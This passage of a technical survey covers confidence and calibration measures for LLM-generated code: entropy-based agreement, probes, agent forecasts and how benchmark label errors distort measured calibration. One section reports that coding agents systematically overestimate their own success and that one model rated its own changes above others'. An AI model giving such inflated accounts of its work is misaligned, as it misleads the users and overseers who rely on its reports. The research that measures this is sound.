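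This makes a confidence threshold worse than random selection there. None of the 285 programs in the most confident quarter of CodeLlama's output passed, while a random quarter would have contained about 18 passing programs. The failing programs also varied much more in confidence than the passing ones, which could mean that some were very predictable text, such as boilerplate, rather than real attempts to solve the task. But a real tool would have to deal with such outputs too.

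Training a model to follow instructions can raise its confidence without making that confidence more informative. For OpenCoder, this training raised the mean token probability of failing MBPP+ programs from 0.869 to 0.922, while the AUC stayed near chance, moving from 0.52 to 0.51. DeepSeek-Coder's confidence in its failing programs also rose, but its AUC improved from 0.44 to 0.57.

### Agreement between several programs

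If a model writes ten programs for one task and they all behave alike, it is at least consistent. Semantic entropy turns this idea into a number. The researcher samples several programs, groups those that behave identically, and computes the entropy of the group sizes. If $P(g)$ is the share of programs in group $g$,

$$H = -\sum_{g} P(g)\ln P(g).$$

Take ten programs in groups of 7, 2 and 1:

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.802.$$

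The entropy is 0 if all ten programs behave alike and $\ln 10 = 2.303$ if no two do. Bouchard and colleagues convert it into a score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1, which gives $1 - 0.802/2.303 = 0.65$.

The score of 0.65 cannot be assumed to be the probability that a program is correct. Each task also gets only one score, so the program in the group of 1 gets the same score as those in the group of 7. The share of the other samples that match a given program does distinguish them. It is 6/9, or 0.67, for a program in the group of 7 and 0 for the program in the group of 1.

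Entropy can also rank a task as more certain even though its largest group is smaller. An even split into two groups of five has an entropy of 0.693, lower than the 0.802 above, but a user who picks from the largest group has the support of only five programs instead of seven.

A different error occurs when the request permits more than one behavior. If half of the samples for the largest-element task behave like `first_max` and half like `last_max`, the entropy is 0.693 even though every program is correct.

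#### Ways of grouping

A researcher can group the programs by running them, by using the symbolic checks described earlier, or by having a model judge equivalence. Running the programs requires inputs but no expected outputs, because the researcher only compares the programs' outputs with each other. The inputs have to expose differences, or `from_zero` would end up in the same group as `first_max`.

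Methods borrowed from natural language work badly for code. Semantic entropy originally used a small model to decide whether one sentence implies another. Bouchard and colleagues found that such a model puts nearly all programs for a task into one group. The resulting entropy had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.53 on Python for four of their five models.

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used contest problems to compare five ways of grouping programs. Running the programs on generated inputs gave the closest relation between entropy and correctness. Symbolic execution gave a much weaker one because it often ran out of time and had to treat the programs as equivalent, and it also explored inputs that the problems did not allow.

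*Code-MUE*, a method by Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Code-MUE*, allows for partial agreement. It runs $N$ programs on the same inputs, half of them boundary cases such as zero or an empty list. It then fills a matrix $W$ with the share of inputs on which each pair of programs behaves identically. The uncertainty is

$$U = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lambda_k \ln \lambda_k,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $W/N$. If every pair of programs matches on all the inputs or on none, the nonzero eigenvalues are simply the group shares. For groups of 7, 2 and 1 the sum is then 0.802 again. The formula gives a different answer when, say, two programs match on 19 inputs out of 20. Ordinary grouping would treat them as unrelated.

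#### What grouping adds

Sharma and David had GPT-3.5 write five programs for each of LiveCodeBench's easy problems and grouped them symbolically. The correlation between the entropy across the groups and the share of tests passed was −0.56, where −1 would be perfect. The probability of the top program had a correlation of only 0.17 with that share. Weighting the five programs equally instead of by their probabilities worked almost as well (−0.51).

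Equal weights are also safer. In one of their examples, another model wrote three wrong programs that all behaved differently, and one of them had 99.95% of the normalised probability. The standard formula gives an entropy of about 0.005 with those weights, which looks like near certainty. With equal weights it is 1.10, the maximum for three programs. (Sharma and David's printed formula leaves out the factor $P(g)$ and gives 7.4, so anyone reusing their method should check which version the code computes.)

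They also used an entropy threshold to decide when the model should withhold its answer, and reported that it let through wrong programs only 0.01% of the time. That cannot be a percentage of LiveCodeBench problems, since a single error among all 831 would be 0.12%. Their other results are consistent with a rate of 1% to 2%.

The most useful comparison is by Bouchard and colleagues, who tested grouping and the one-output scores on the same programs. Five models wrote eleven programs for each of 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which programs were equivalent. The scores based on these groups had the highest AUC in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. On Python, entropy had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 to 0.76 for the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.60 to 0.80 for the stated confidence and 0.75 to 0.83 for the probability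 of "True".

The skill scores in this table follow from the Brier scores and pass rates that they report for the entropy-based confidence, without any adjustment:

| Model | Python AUC | Python skill | Java AUC | Java skill | SQL AUC | SQL skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.70 | −0.03 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
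| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | −0.27 | 0.66 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

A raw skill of 0.38 is far above any in Spiess and colleagues' comparison, but the skill depends on the model and the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence score ranks its Python programs well but still does worse than always predicting the base rate, because the model is right 91% of the time and the score is too low.

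The score has almost no value as a probability on Java, and the labels may be part of the reason. The Java tasks are translations of MBPP's introductory exercises, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro passed only 53% of them, compared with 91% of the Python contest problems. Vague descriptions or faulty tests could explain the low pass rate, and no confidence score can predict whether a correct program will fail a faulty test.

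Ren and colleagues report the strongest correlations, with one as strong as −0.987 between Code-MUE's uncertainty and correctness for GPT-4.1 mini on HumanEval. Part of this is automatic, because when nearly every sample passes a task, nearly all samples also behave alike. Their AUC figures, from 0.54 to 0.92, measure something different from the others in this section because they count a task as solved if any of 100 sampled programs passes. A high AUC therefore shows that the uncertainty predicts whether the model can solve the task at all, not whether the program a user receives is correct.

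In their experiments, the average AUC rose from 0.635 with 5 programs per task to 0.765 with 25 and 0.782 with 100. At 100 samples, generating the programs took 93% of the running time, while executing them took almost none. Bouchard and colleagues got most of the benefit from five extra programs.

The scores differ in what a researcher must have available:

| Score | Token probabilities | Extra programs | Other requirements |
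|---|---|---|---|
| Average, product or minimum | For the whole program | None | None |
| Stated number | Not needed | None | One more question to the model |
| Probability of "True" | For one short answer | None | One more question to the model |
| Probe | Not needed | None | Internal activations and labelled programs |
| Agreement, grouped by running | Not needed | About 5 to 100 | Test inputs and a safe place to run code |
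| Agreement, grouped by a model | Not needed | About 5 to 10 | Up to 15 comparisons for 5 extra programs |

### When every sample makes the same mistake

Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If all ten samples for the largest-element task start `best` at 0, as `from_zero` does, they form a single group, so the entropy is 0 and the confidence is 1. More samples from the same model would not help, because nearly all of them would contain the same mistake.

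Ren and colleagues describe a HumanEval task that asks for the even digits between two whole numbers, so the answer can contain only 2, 4, 6 and 8. DeepSeek-Coder kept writing programs that returned even numbers, including 10 and 12. Its uncertainty was 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1, but none of its programs passed. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many more programs for even numbers than for even digits.

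Wei and colleagues measured how often a model's wrong programs behave the same way. They had two open models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each write six programs for every easy LiveCodeBench problem, and looked at problems where at least three of the six were wrong. At least five of the six programs had the same wrong behaviour on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

Rathnasuriya and Yang's results support the same conclusion. They sampled 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks. CodeLlama produced no passing program for about 90 tasks, and the two strongest models produced none for 45 to 50. If the tests are correct, any samples that agree on those tasks agree on a wrong answer.

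Wei and colleagues address this by mixing programs from different models, which often make different mistakes. With three programs from each of the two models, a group of five or more wrong programs can form only if both models make the same mistake, and such a group appeared on just 6% of the problems.

For $L$ models, their ensemble semantic entropy averages the models' group shares and takes the entropy of the result. It splits into two parts,

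$$H_{\text{ens}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} H_\ell + D,$$

where $H_\ell$ is the entropy of model $\ell$ alone and $D$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the models disagree. Suppose one model always writes `from_zero` and another always writes `first_max`. Each has an entropy of 0, but together they have $\ln 2 = 0.69$, all of it from $D$. This flags the task as doubtful without indicating which model is right.

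Mixing models helped most when they came from different developers. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B strengthened the correlation with correctness from −0.67 to −0.74, and adding Qwen3-Coder-30B to gpt-oss-20B strengthened it from −0.60 to −0.71. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, which comes from the same developer, did not improve the correlation.

The effect on decisions was larger. Wei and colleagues set the threshold to accept 5% of the wrong programs, then measured the share of correct programs it accepted. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 40% to 72%. Some of the increase may come from changes in the programs, since the second model wrote half of the candidates.

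The opposite failure, high uncertainty about a correct approach, also occurs. For one HumanEval task, a model wrote a brute-force program that gives the right count but takes far too long on large inputs. Code-MUE never counts two timeouts as agreement, so its uncertainty score was high. That choice is sensible if speed matters to the user.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe turns a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing code, into a score. For activations $h$, a simple probe computes

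$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit programs that already have correctness labels. Once trained, it is very cheap to run. As in Gros and Devanbu's experiment, the activations need not come from the model that wrote the code.

A probe may learn only what correct programs look like in its training data. Gros and Devanbu's probe did poorly on RepoCod when they trained it on their other three datasets. Researchers should test probes on a whole held-out dataset in this way, because a random split puts similar tasks in both the training and test sets.

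Rathnasuriya and Yang found a hint that activations contain information that token probabilities do not. They measured the effective rank of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. In CodeLlama and QwenCoder, failing HumanEval+ programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones in many middle and later layers. They call this exploratory and did not build a predictor from it. The effective rank cannot exceed the number of tokens, so longer programs could account for some of the difference.

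### Agents that forecast their own success

Several of these methods are impractical for coding agents. One attempt can take 15 minutes, so ten samples per task can take two and a half hours of total running time, and the final change may depend on hundreds of earlier steps. Most studies of agents therefore prompt the model for a numerical confidence score.

Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers predicted far more success than the agents achieved, also asked for forecasts at other times. They define the target as

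$$P(\text{agent succeeds on the task} \mid \text{information so far}).$$

Before the attempt, a second agent built on the same model could read the repository but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change.

Seeing the finished change did not improve the ranking. These are the AUCs on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks:

| Model | Before the attempt | Ordinary review afterwards | Review that looks for bugs |
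|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With 100 tasks, the AUC estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUC before the attempt runs from 0.50 to 0.75, so none of these differences is reliable on its own. Some labels are also wrong, given the faults in the old version of SWE-bench Pro, which would pull every AUC towards 0.5.

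Still, the individual cases suggest how seeing a finished change can make a reviewer overconfident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the fix depended on knowing the exact name of an option in another program. The reviewer saw plausible code and gave 82%, but the change failed.

Forecasts fell over the course of an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. But the estimates fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE improved from 0.32 at the one-quarter point to 0.19 at three quarters, but its AUC stayed at 0.53, so the improvement came from a lower average estimate and not from better predictions of which attempts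 would succeed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. The new prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by about the same amount for successful changes (11 points on average) as for failed ones (12 points). Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points for successful changes and 16 for failed ones. A useful review should lower estimates more for failed changes, as Claude Opus 4.5's did, but the difference could be due to chance.

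In one of the better cases, a change to the website Open Library added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the change an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, after correctly finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they are all too optimistic. Before the attempts, the three models agreed on whether they would succeed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models had to look for problems, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Models favouring their own work isn't the main cause of the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points higher than those of other developers' models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's changes 19 points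 above its own, and every model was overconfident about every model's changes.

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a draft model to score the text that a much larger agent produces, instead of relying on the agent's assessment of its own work. In the main experiments, the draft model has 4 billion parameters and the agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, has 480 billion. The method needs only the agent's output, so it could also work where a provider hides token probabilities.

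On SWE-bench Verified, the agent's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.57. An untrained draft model reached 0.61, and training it to imitate the agent raised its AUC to 0.77. A method with access to the agent's internals reached 0.82. That is a much better ranking than Kaddour and colleagues got from any prompt, though the agents and tasks differ.

Although the score gave a better ranking, using it to veto work that seemed likely to fail lowered the share of tasks solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the share fell from 49% to 44%, so the vetoes probably stopped some attempts that would have succeeded. On DA-Code, a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, it fell from 64% to 63%. The researchers describe the output as a failure score rather than a calibrated probability, and say it needs recalibration before any policy relies on its numerical value.

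## How the choice of label changes measured calibration

ECE, the Brier score and AUC all depend on the correctness labels, so measured calibration can change while the confidence scores stay the same. Take again the ten programs that illustrated these measures. Five had a score of 0.9, and three of those were correct. The other five had a score of 0.5, and two were correct. Now suppose that someone finds a bug in one of the three correct programs at 0.9, or discovers that one of the two incorrect ones was correct after all:

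| Labels at 0.9 | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 correct | 0.30 | 0.37 | −0.54 | 0.50 |
| 3 of 5 correct (original) | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.60 |
| 4 of 5 correct | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

One wrong label hardly changes measured calibration in a sample of thousands of programs. But if a test suite mislabels 10% of the programs and all the errors fall among those with high confidence scores, the results shift as much as they would from one such error in a sample of ten.

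### Constant error rates

Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of incorrect programs that the label marks as correct, and $b$ the false-fail rate, the share of correct programs that it marks as incorrect. Among programs with a given confidence, let $c$ be the share that are truly correct. The programs labelled correct are then the correct ones that escape a false fail, $(1-b)c$, plus the incorrect ones that get a false pass, $a(1-c)$. The share labelled correct is

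$$q = (1-b)c + a(1-c) = a + (1-a-b)c.$$

With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, a true share of 0.9 appears as 0.815, 0.5 appears as 0.475, and 0.1 appears as 0.135. The errors pull every share towards $a/(a+b)$, which is one third here. A perfectly calibrated model therefore looks overconfident at high scores and slightly underconfident at low ones.

Incorrect labels can also hide overconfidence. Suppose that all correct programs and half of incorrect programs pass the tests. If 80% of the programs with a score of 0.9 are correct, then $0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.9$ of them pass, so the score looks perfectly calibrated when measured against test results.

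Label errors also limit how well a forecaster can score, even one that knows which programs are truly correct. Such a forecaster would give the correct programs a probability of 1 and the rest 0. With half the programs correct and the error rates above, 7.5% of the labels would be wrong, so the forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.075 and a skill score of only 0.70.

AUC moves towards 0.5. The formula that Sun and colleagues proved for a single generated test applies to any label with constant error rates. If $r$ is the true base rate and $\bar q$ the share of all programs labelled correct, then

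$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} - \tfrac12 = \frac{r(1-r)}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}\,(1-a-b)\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac12\right).$$

A true AUC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.76 when half the programs are correct and about 0.70 when only a tenth are. The drop is larger on hard benchmarks because fewer programs are correct, so false passes make up a larger share of those labelled correct.

The same algebra gives the label error rate needed to account for all of a model's measured overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviewers predicted 73% success on the old version of SWE-bench Pro, and 35% of its changes passed. For the true rate to be 73%, the tests would have to reject at least $1 - 0.35/0.73 = 52\%$ of the correct changes. For Gemini 3 Pro, which predicted 77% and achieved 22%, they would have to reject at least 71%. If the tests rejected 30% of correct changes, in line with OpenAI's estimate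 of the share of broken tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex's true success rate would be about 50%, still well below its forecast. Label errors therefore probably account for some of the overconfidence, but they would have to be far more common than OpenAI estimated to account for all of it. This calculation uses only overall averages, so it holds even if the errors depend on confidence.

### Correcting for known error rates

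Solving the equation for $c$ gives the correction:

$$c = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

The correction works as long as $a + b$ is below 1. A researcher can apply it to each bin of a reliability diagram and recompute ECE. For the ten programs, with the same error rates, it changes the shares of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.647 and 0.412, and ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.17.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) applies the correction to each label instead. A pass counts as $(1-a)/(1-a-b)$ and a failure as $-a/(1-a-b)$, or 1.118 and −0.059 here. Both values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but their average in a bin is the corrected share.

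Corrected labels work for the Brier score too, with one precaution. An ordinary label $y$ is 0 or 1, so $y^2 = y$ and

$$(p-y)^2 = p^2 + (1-2p)\,y.$$

The corrected label has to replace $y$ on the right-hand side, because it does not equal its own square and would give the wrong answer on the left. For the ten programs, the corrected skill score is −0.09 instead of −0.16.

Collecting more programs reduces sampling noise but not the bias from label errors. The correction multiplies this noise by $1/(1-a-b)$. ECE is sensitive to the noise because it adds up absolute gaps, so random gaps count as miscalibration. Hanada and Futami simulated perfectly calibrated scores for 8,000 examples, each with three unreliable labels, and their corrected ECE was still off by about 0.013 on average.

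Label errors do more harm when the labels are used to adjust the scores. In one experiment, Hanada and Futami randomly flipped some of the labels in a dataset for predicting people's incomes. Against the original labels, the predictions had an average ECE of 0.066. Platt scaling fitted to the noisy labels raised it to 0.123, while fitting to corrected labels lowered it to 0.024. They also tested photographs that three people had each sorted into categories, with real mistakes instead of random flips. Recalibrating to these people's answers cut ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against the same kind of answers, but raised it when measured against the dataset's original labels. Neither experiment involved code, but the same arithmetic applies to code models.

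#### Finding the error rates

Benchmark audits often report the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which is not $a$, the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose that 70% of a model's patches pass, 10% of the passes are wrong, and 20% of the failures are correct. Out of 100 patches, 7 are false passes and 6 are false fails, so $63 + 6 = 69$ are correct and 31 are incorrect. The false-pass rate $a$ is therefore $7/31$, or 23%, and the false-fail rate is $6/69$, or 9%. Using 0.10 and 0.20 in the formula instead would give the wrong correction.

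The rates depend on the model as well as the test suite. If a model makes subtle mistakes, more of its incorrect programs will pass the same tests than if its programs crash.

If nobody can establish the truth, several imperfect labels for the same programs can sometimes reveal their own error rates. Hanada and Futami prove that two labels are enough if the researcher also splits the programs into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. Write $\delta_j = 1 - a_j - b_j$ for the reliability of label $j$, and $\mu$ for the unknown share correct in a group. In each group,

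$$q_1 = a_1 + \delta_1\mu, \qquad q_2 = a_2 + \delta_2\mu, \qquad \text{cov} = \delta_1\delta_2\,\mu(1-\mu),$$

where cov is the covariance between the two labels, or how far they agree beyond chance. Two groups give six equations for the six unknowns: two error rates per label and one share correct per group. Each label has to be better than chance, and the two groups must differ in their share correct. With three labels, the split is unnecessary.

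The method assumes that the labels' errors are independent once a program's true correctness is fixed. For code this is often doubtful. If a test suite omits lists of negative numbers and a reviewer overlooks them too, both will label `from_zero` correct, and their agreement counts in the equations as evidence that both are reliable. A carefully checked random sample is safer.

### When the errors depend on confidence

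The correction also requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same at every confidence level. In Hanada and Futami's formulation, a program's score must be independent of whether its label is wrong, given whether the program is actually correct. Test suites can easily violate this assumption.

#### One bad test, many false fails

A faulty test usually rejects every ordinary solution to its task, as the pylint test that imports `get_annotation` does. If solutions to such tasks also tend to get high scores, or tend to get low ones, the labeling errors are concentrated at that end of the scale.

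Suppose a perfectly calibrated model writes 100 programs with a score of 0.9, of which 90 are correct, and 100 with a score of 0.5, of which 50 are correct. Bad tests reject 14 of the 140 correct programs, so $b = 0.10$, and pass no incorrect ones.

| | At 0.9 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Measured, false fails spread evenly | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| After correction | 0.90 | 0.50 |
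| Measured, false fails all at 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| After correction | 0.84 | 0.56 |

ECE is 0.07 for both sets of measured shares. If the false fails are spread evenly, the correction lowers ECE to zero. If they are all at confidence 0.9, the correction lowers ECE only to 0.06 and makes the model look underconfident at 0.5.

Correct programs that fail the tests could cluster at high confidence if the model is more confident on tasks with clear descriptions and the tests check something those descriptions omit. Memorization would have the opposite effect. A model that has memorized the original fix may use a name that the test requires but the description omits, and so pass with high confidence, while its correct solutions to tasks it has not memorized fail with lower confidence. These wrongly failed solutions then cluster at low confidence, which makes the confidence score look more informative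 than it is.

Clustering by task also reduces the amount of independent evidence. Twenty programs for a task with a bad test can produce twenty false failures, all from one cause. Statistical uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole tasks, because treating the programs as independent would underestimate it.

#### Scores that share the label's blind spots

False passes can be even more strongly correlated with confidence. Suppose a tool has the model write tests, runs each program on them, and gives a confidence of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Out of 100 programs for tasks like the largest-element one, 60 are correct, 20 have an obvious bug and 20 make the same mistake as `from_zero`. Neither the model's tests nor the benchmark's include a list of negative numbers. All 80 programs with a confidence of 1 pass the benchmark's tests, and the other 20 fail them. Measured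 ECE is 0 and AUC is 1, but only 75% of the programs with a confidence of 1 are correct, so the true ECE is 0.20.

The correction fails here even though the error rates are known. Half of the 40 incorrect programs pass, so $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. For the group with a confidence of 0, the correction gives $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$, which is impossible for a share. A corrected share far below 0 or above 1 is a sign that the errors depend on confidence, though a small excess may be sampling noise.

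In the extreme case, the score and the label come from the same tests. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* includes a score equal to the share of the 20 programs for a task that passed the security checks, and those checks also supply the labels. The score's ECE is 0.00 for all three models at every setting. For GPT-4o-mini, the Brier scores imply a skill of about 0.7 or more, far above any of the unadjusted scores discussed so far. The study notes that the score is calibrated by construction and cannot distinguish between programs for the same task. A developer would have no use for it, because anyone who has the hidden tests can look at each program's result directly.

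#### Checking each bin separately

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that correcting a calibration error requires only the average label noise in each bin. Estimating that average is much easier than identifying which labels are wrong. The paper's method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but checking labels by hand in each bin can provide the averages without that assumption.

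Take a bin of 200 programs with scores near 0.9, of which 140 pass and 60 fail. A reviewer who cannot see the scores checks 40 random passes and finds 4 wrong, then checks 20 random failures and finds 10 correct. The estimated share correct is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78,$$

compared with a pass rate of 0.70. The estimate is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small samples can reveal a large error in the label but not a small one.

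### Exact match and tests on the same completions

The line-completion experiment by Spiess and colleagues provides the most direct comparison of two labels for generated code. Of GPT-3.5's completions, 33.2% passed all the tests and 24.0% matched the original line exactly. The researchers report that the unadjusted scores were well calibrated only for exact match on completion, and poorly calibrated for passing tests.

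The product of a line's token probabilities is the probability that the model assigns to that exact line. If a model's next-token probabilities are calibrated on existing code, as Codex's were, this product should roughly match the chance that the original developer wrote the same line, but it should underestimate the chance that the line works. Suppose there are two equally good ways to write a line and the model gives each a probability of 0.45. Whichever one it writes has a 45% chance of matching the original but a 90% chance of being correct.

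The same finding cannot be true of the average token probability, which had an ECE of 0.46 against the tests. If the average was too high throughout, its mean was about 0.79. ECE is never smaller than the difference between the mean score and the base rate, so switching to exact match, the stricter label, must have raised the average's ECE to at least 0.55. The product had an ECE of 0.15 against the tests. If it was too low throughout, its mean was about 0.18, only six percentage points below the exact-match rate.

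Spiess and colleagues do not publish the unadjusted figures for exact match. They do give both sets of results after Platt scaling, and these skill scores differ greatly:

| Model and score | Skill, passing tests | Skill, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, product | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3.5, average | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Codex, product | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Codex, average | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| CodeGen2, product | 0.08 | 0.41 |
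| CodeGen2, average | 0.07 | 0.30 |

ECE hardly changes (0.02 to 0.04 for tests, 0.01 to 0.03 for exact match) because Platt scaling has already corrected the average level of the scores. Skill changes because token probabilities are about four times as useful for predicting whether a line matches the original as for predicting whether it passes the tests. Memorization may explain part of that difference, since the lines come from popular public projects that the models could have seen in training. Scores obtained by asking GPT-3.5 whether its line was correct had no skill under either label.

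#### How often the two labels disagreed

Spiess and colleagues write that about half of the completions that passed did not match the original, and that 6.89% of the cases with an exact match did not pass. Read literally, these statements do not fit the totals. If 6.89% of the exact matches had failed, about 22.3% of all completions would have both matched and passed, and only a third of the passing ones would have differed from the original. The numbers agree if 6.89% is a share of all completions, so the table below is a reconstruction that assumes this.

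| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly | 17.1% | 6.9% | 24.0% |
| Did not match | 16.1% | 59.9% | 76.0% |
| Total | 33.2% | 66.8% | 100% |

On this reading, 49% of the passing completions differ from the original, which fits "about half". The tests rejected 29% of the exact matches, which are the developers' own code, so nearly all these rejections must be false fails. The researchers traced them to flaky tests that depended on the network, the order of execution and other conditions.

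A rate of 29% is high compared with the 7% of tests that DyPyBench reports as failing on the original projects, 31 of which had no failures out of 50. A completion counted as correct only if every test in its project passed, so one unreliable test could have rejected many good completions in the same project. That would be another case of false fails clustering by task.

The reconstruction also affects how to read the 52% pass rate of completions with an average token probability above 90%. If the tests wrongly rejected 29% of correct lines at every confidence level and accepted no wrong ones, the share of these completions that were correct would be $0.52/0.71$, or about 73%. GPT-3.5 would still be overconfident, but by about half as much. If the 6.89% is instead a share of the exact matches, the corrected share is only 56%. False passes would lower both estimates.

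### Three labels for the same repairs

Larger differences appear when models repair existing code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, had 14 open models fix 1,041 security flaws in JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They labelled each fix in three ways:

- Exact match requires the same text as the developers' fix, apart from spacing.
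- Edit progress requires the model's version to be closer to the developers' fix than the flawed code was, measured by the number of edits still needed.
- Checks passed requires a static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, to stop reporting the flaw and to report no new one.

Here are the shares of fixes that counted as correct for three of the models:

| Model | Exact match | Edit progress | Checks passed |
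|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7% | 16.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.7% | 31.2% | 72.9% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 12.0% | 29.0% | 44.9% |

The labels even rank the models differently. CodeLlama-70B is best by exact match and near the bottom by checks passed.

Lin and colleagues write that the choice of metric "determines the calibration target", and no single set of scores can be calibrated for all three labels. ECE is at least the difference between the mean score and the base rate, so the ECEs under two labels must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. For Qwen2.5-72B, the base rates for edit progress and checks passed differ by 0.54, so the two ECEs add up to at least 0.54 whatever the scores are.

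Fitting a separate adjustment for each label removes most of the difference in ECE but not the difference in usefulness. The best confidence score overall was the lowest token probability in each fix. For Qwen2.5-72B, the ECE of this score after Platt scaling was 0.02 for edit progress and 0.05 for checks passed. The Brier scores imply a skill of roughly 0.1 for edit progress and about zero for checks passed. Across the 14 models, the rank correlation between the lowest token probability and the label ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 for edit progress and from 0.00 to 0.18 for checks passed. As with the line completions, token probabilities predict closeness to a developer's text better than they predict whether a problem has gone away.

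None of these labels is a good substitute for correctness. A fix can be closer to the developers' version and still be unsafe, and a static analysis tool might stop flagging a function because the model deleted it. Lin and colleagues dropped exact match as a calibration target for the security fixes because it gave too few correct examples. That is statistically sensible, but it means the remaining results use the two more lenient labels.

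Open-ended text has the same problem. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) cites evidence that different ways of judging free-form answers often give conflicting results and can reverse a study's conclusions. It uses multiple-choice questions for that reason. Studies of code generation can't avoid the problem this way, because choosing among prepared programs would be a different task.

### Weak and strengthened tests

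No known study measures the calibration of the same scores under both a benchmark's original tests and a stronger suite, though a researcher with stored programs and scores would only need to rerun the tests. In a related comparison, Sun and colleagues used ACES to rank one set of GPT-3.5 programs. The top-ranked program was correct on 84.15% of tasks under HumanEval's tests and 74.39% under HumanEval+'s. They measured how often ACES chose a correct program, but not whether any score matched the probability that a program was correct.

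Adding tests can only lower the share of programs labelled correct, so part of the change in measured calibration is arithmetic. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, so any fixed set of confidence scores for those programs would shift 12.2 points towards overconfidence on average. With the new tests, a mean score of 0.88 would go from about right to too high, and a mean of 0.76 would go from too low to about right.

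The effect on ranking is harder to predict, and determining it would require the missing experiment. If the programs that fail only the new tests already had lower scores, AUC could rise. If their mistakes look like ordinary code, as `from_zero` does, these programs may have scores as high as those of the correct programs, and AUC could fall.

### Code-test calibration

Menet and colleagues defined a different property in February 2026, which they call code-test calibration. A model has it if, for every program $x$,

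$$P(\text{a new program behaves like } x) = P(x \text{ passes a new test suite}),$$

where the same model writes both the new program and the new test suite for the task. The left side is the agreement-based confidence described earlier, in the limit of many samples. The right side is how often the model's own tests accept the program.

Neither side of the equation depends on whether the program is correct, so a model can be perfectly code-test calibrated even if every program it writes is wrong. This happens if the model always writes `from_zero`, which is incorrect, and its tests always expect `from_zero`'s outputs and reject everything else. Both sides then equal 1 for `from_zero` and 0 for all other programs.

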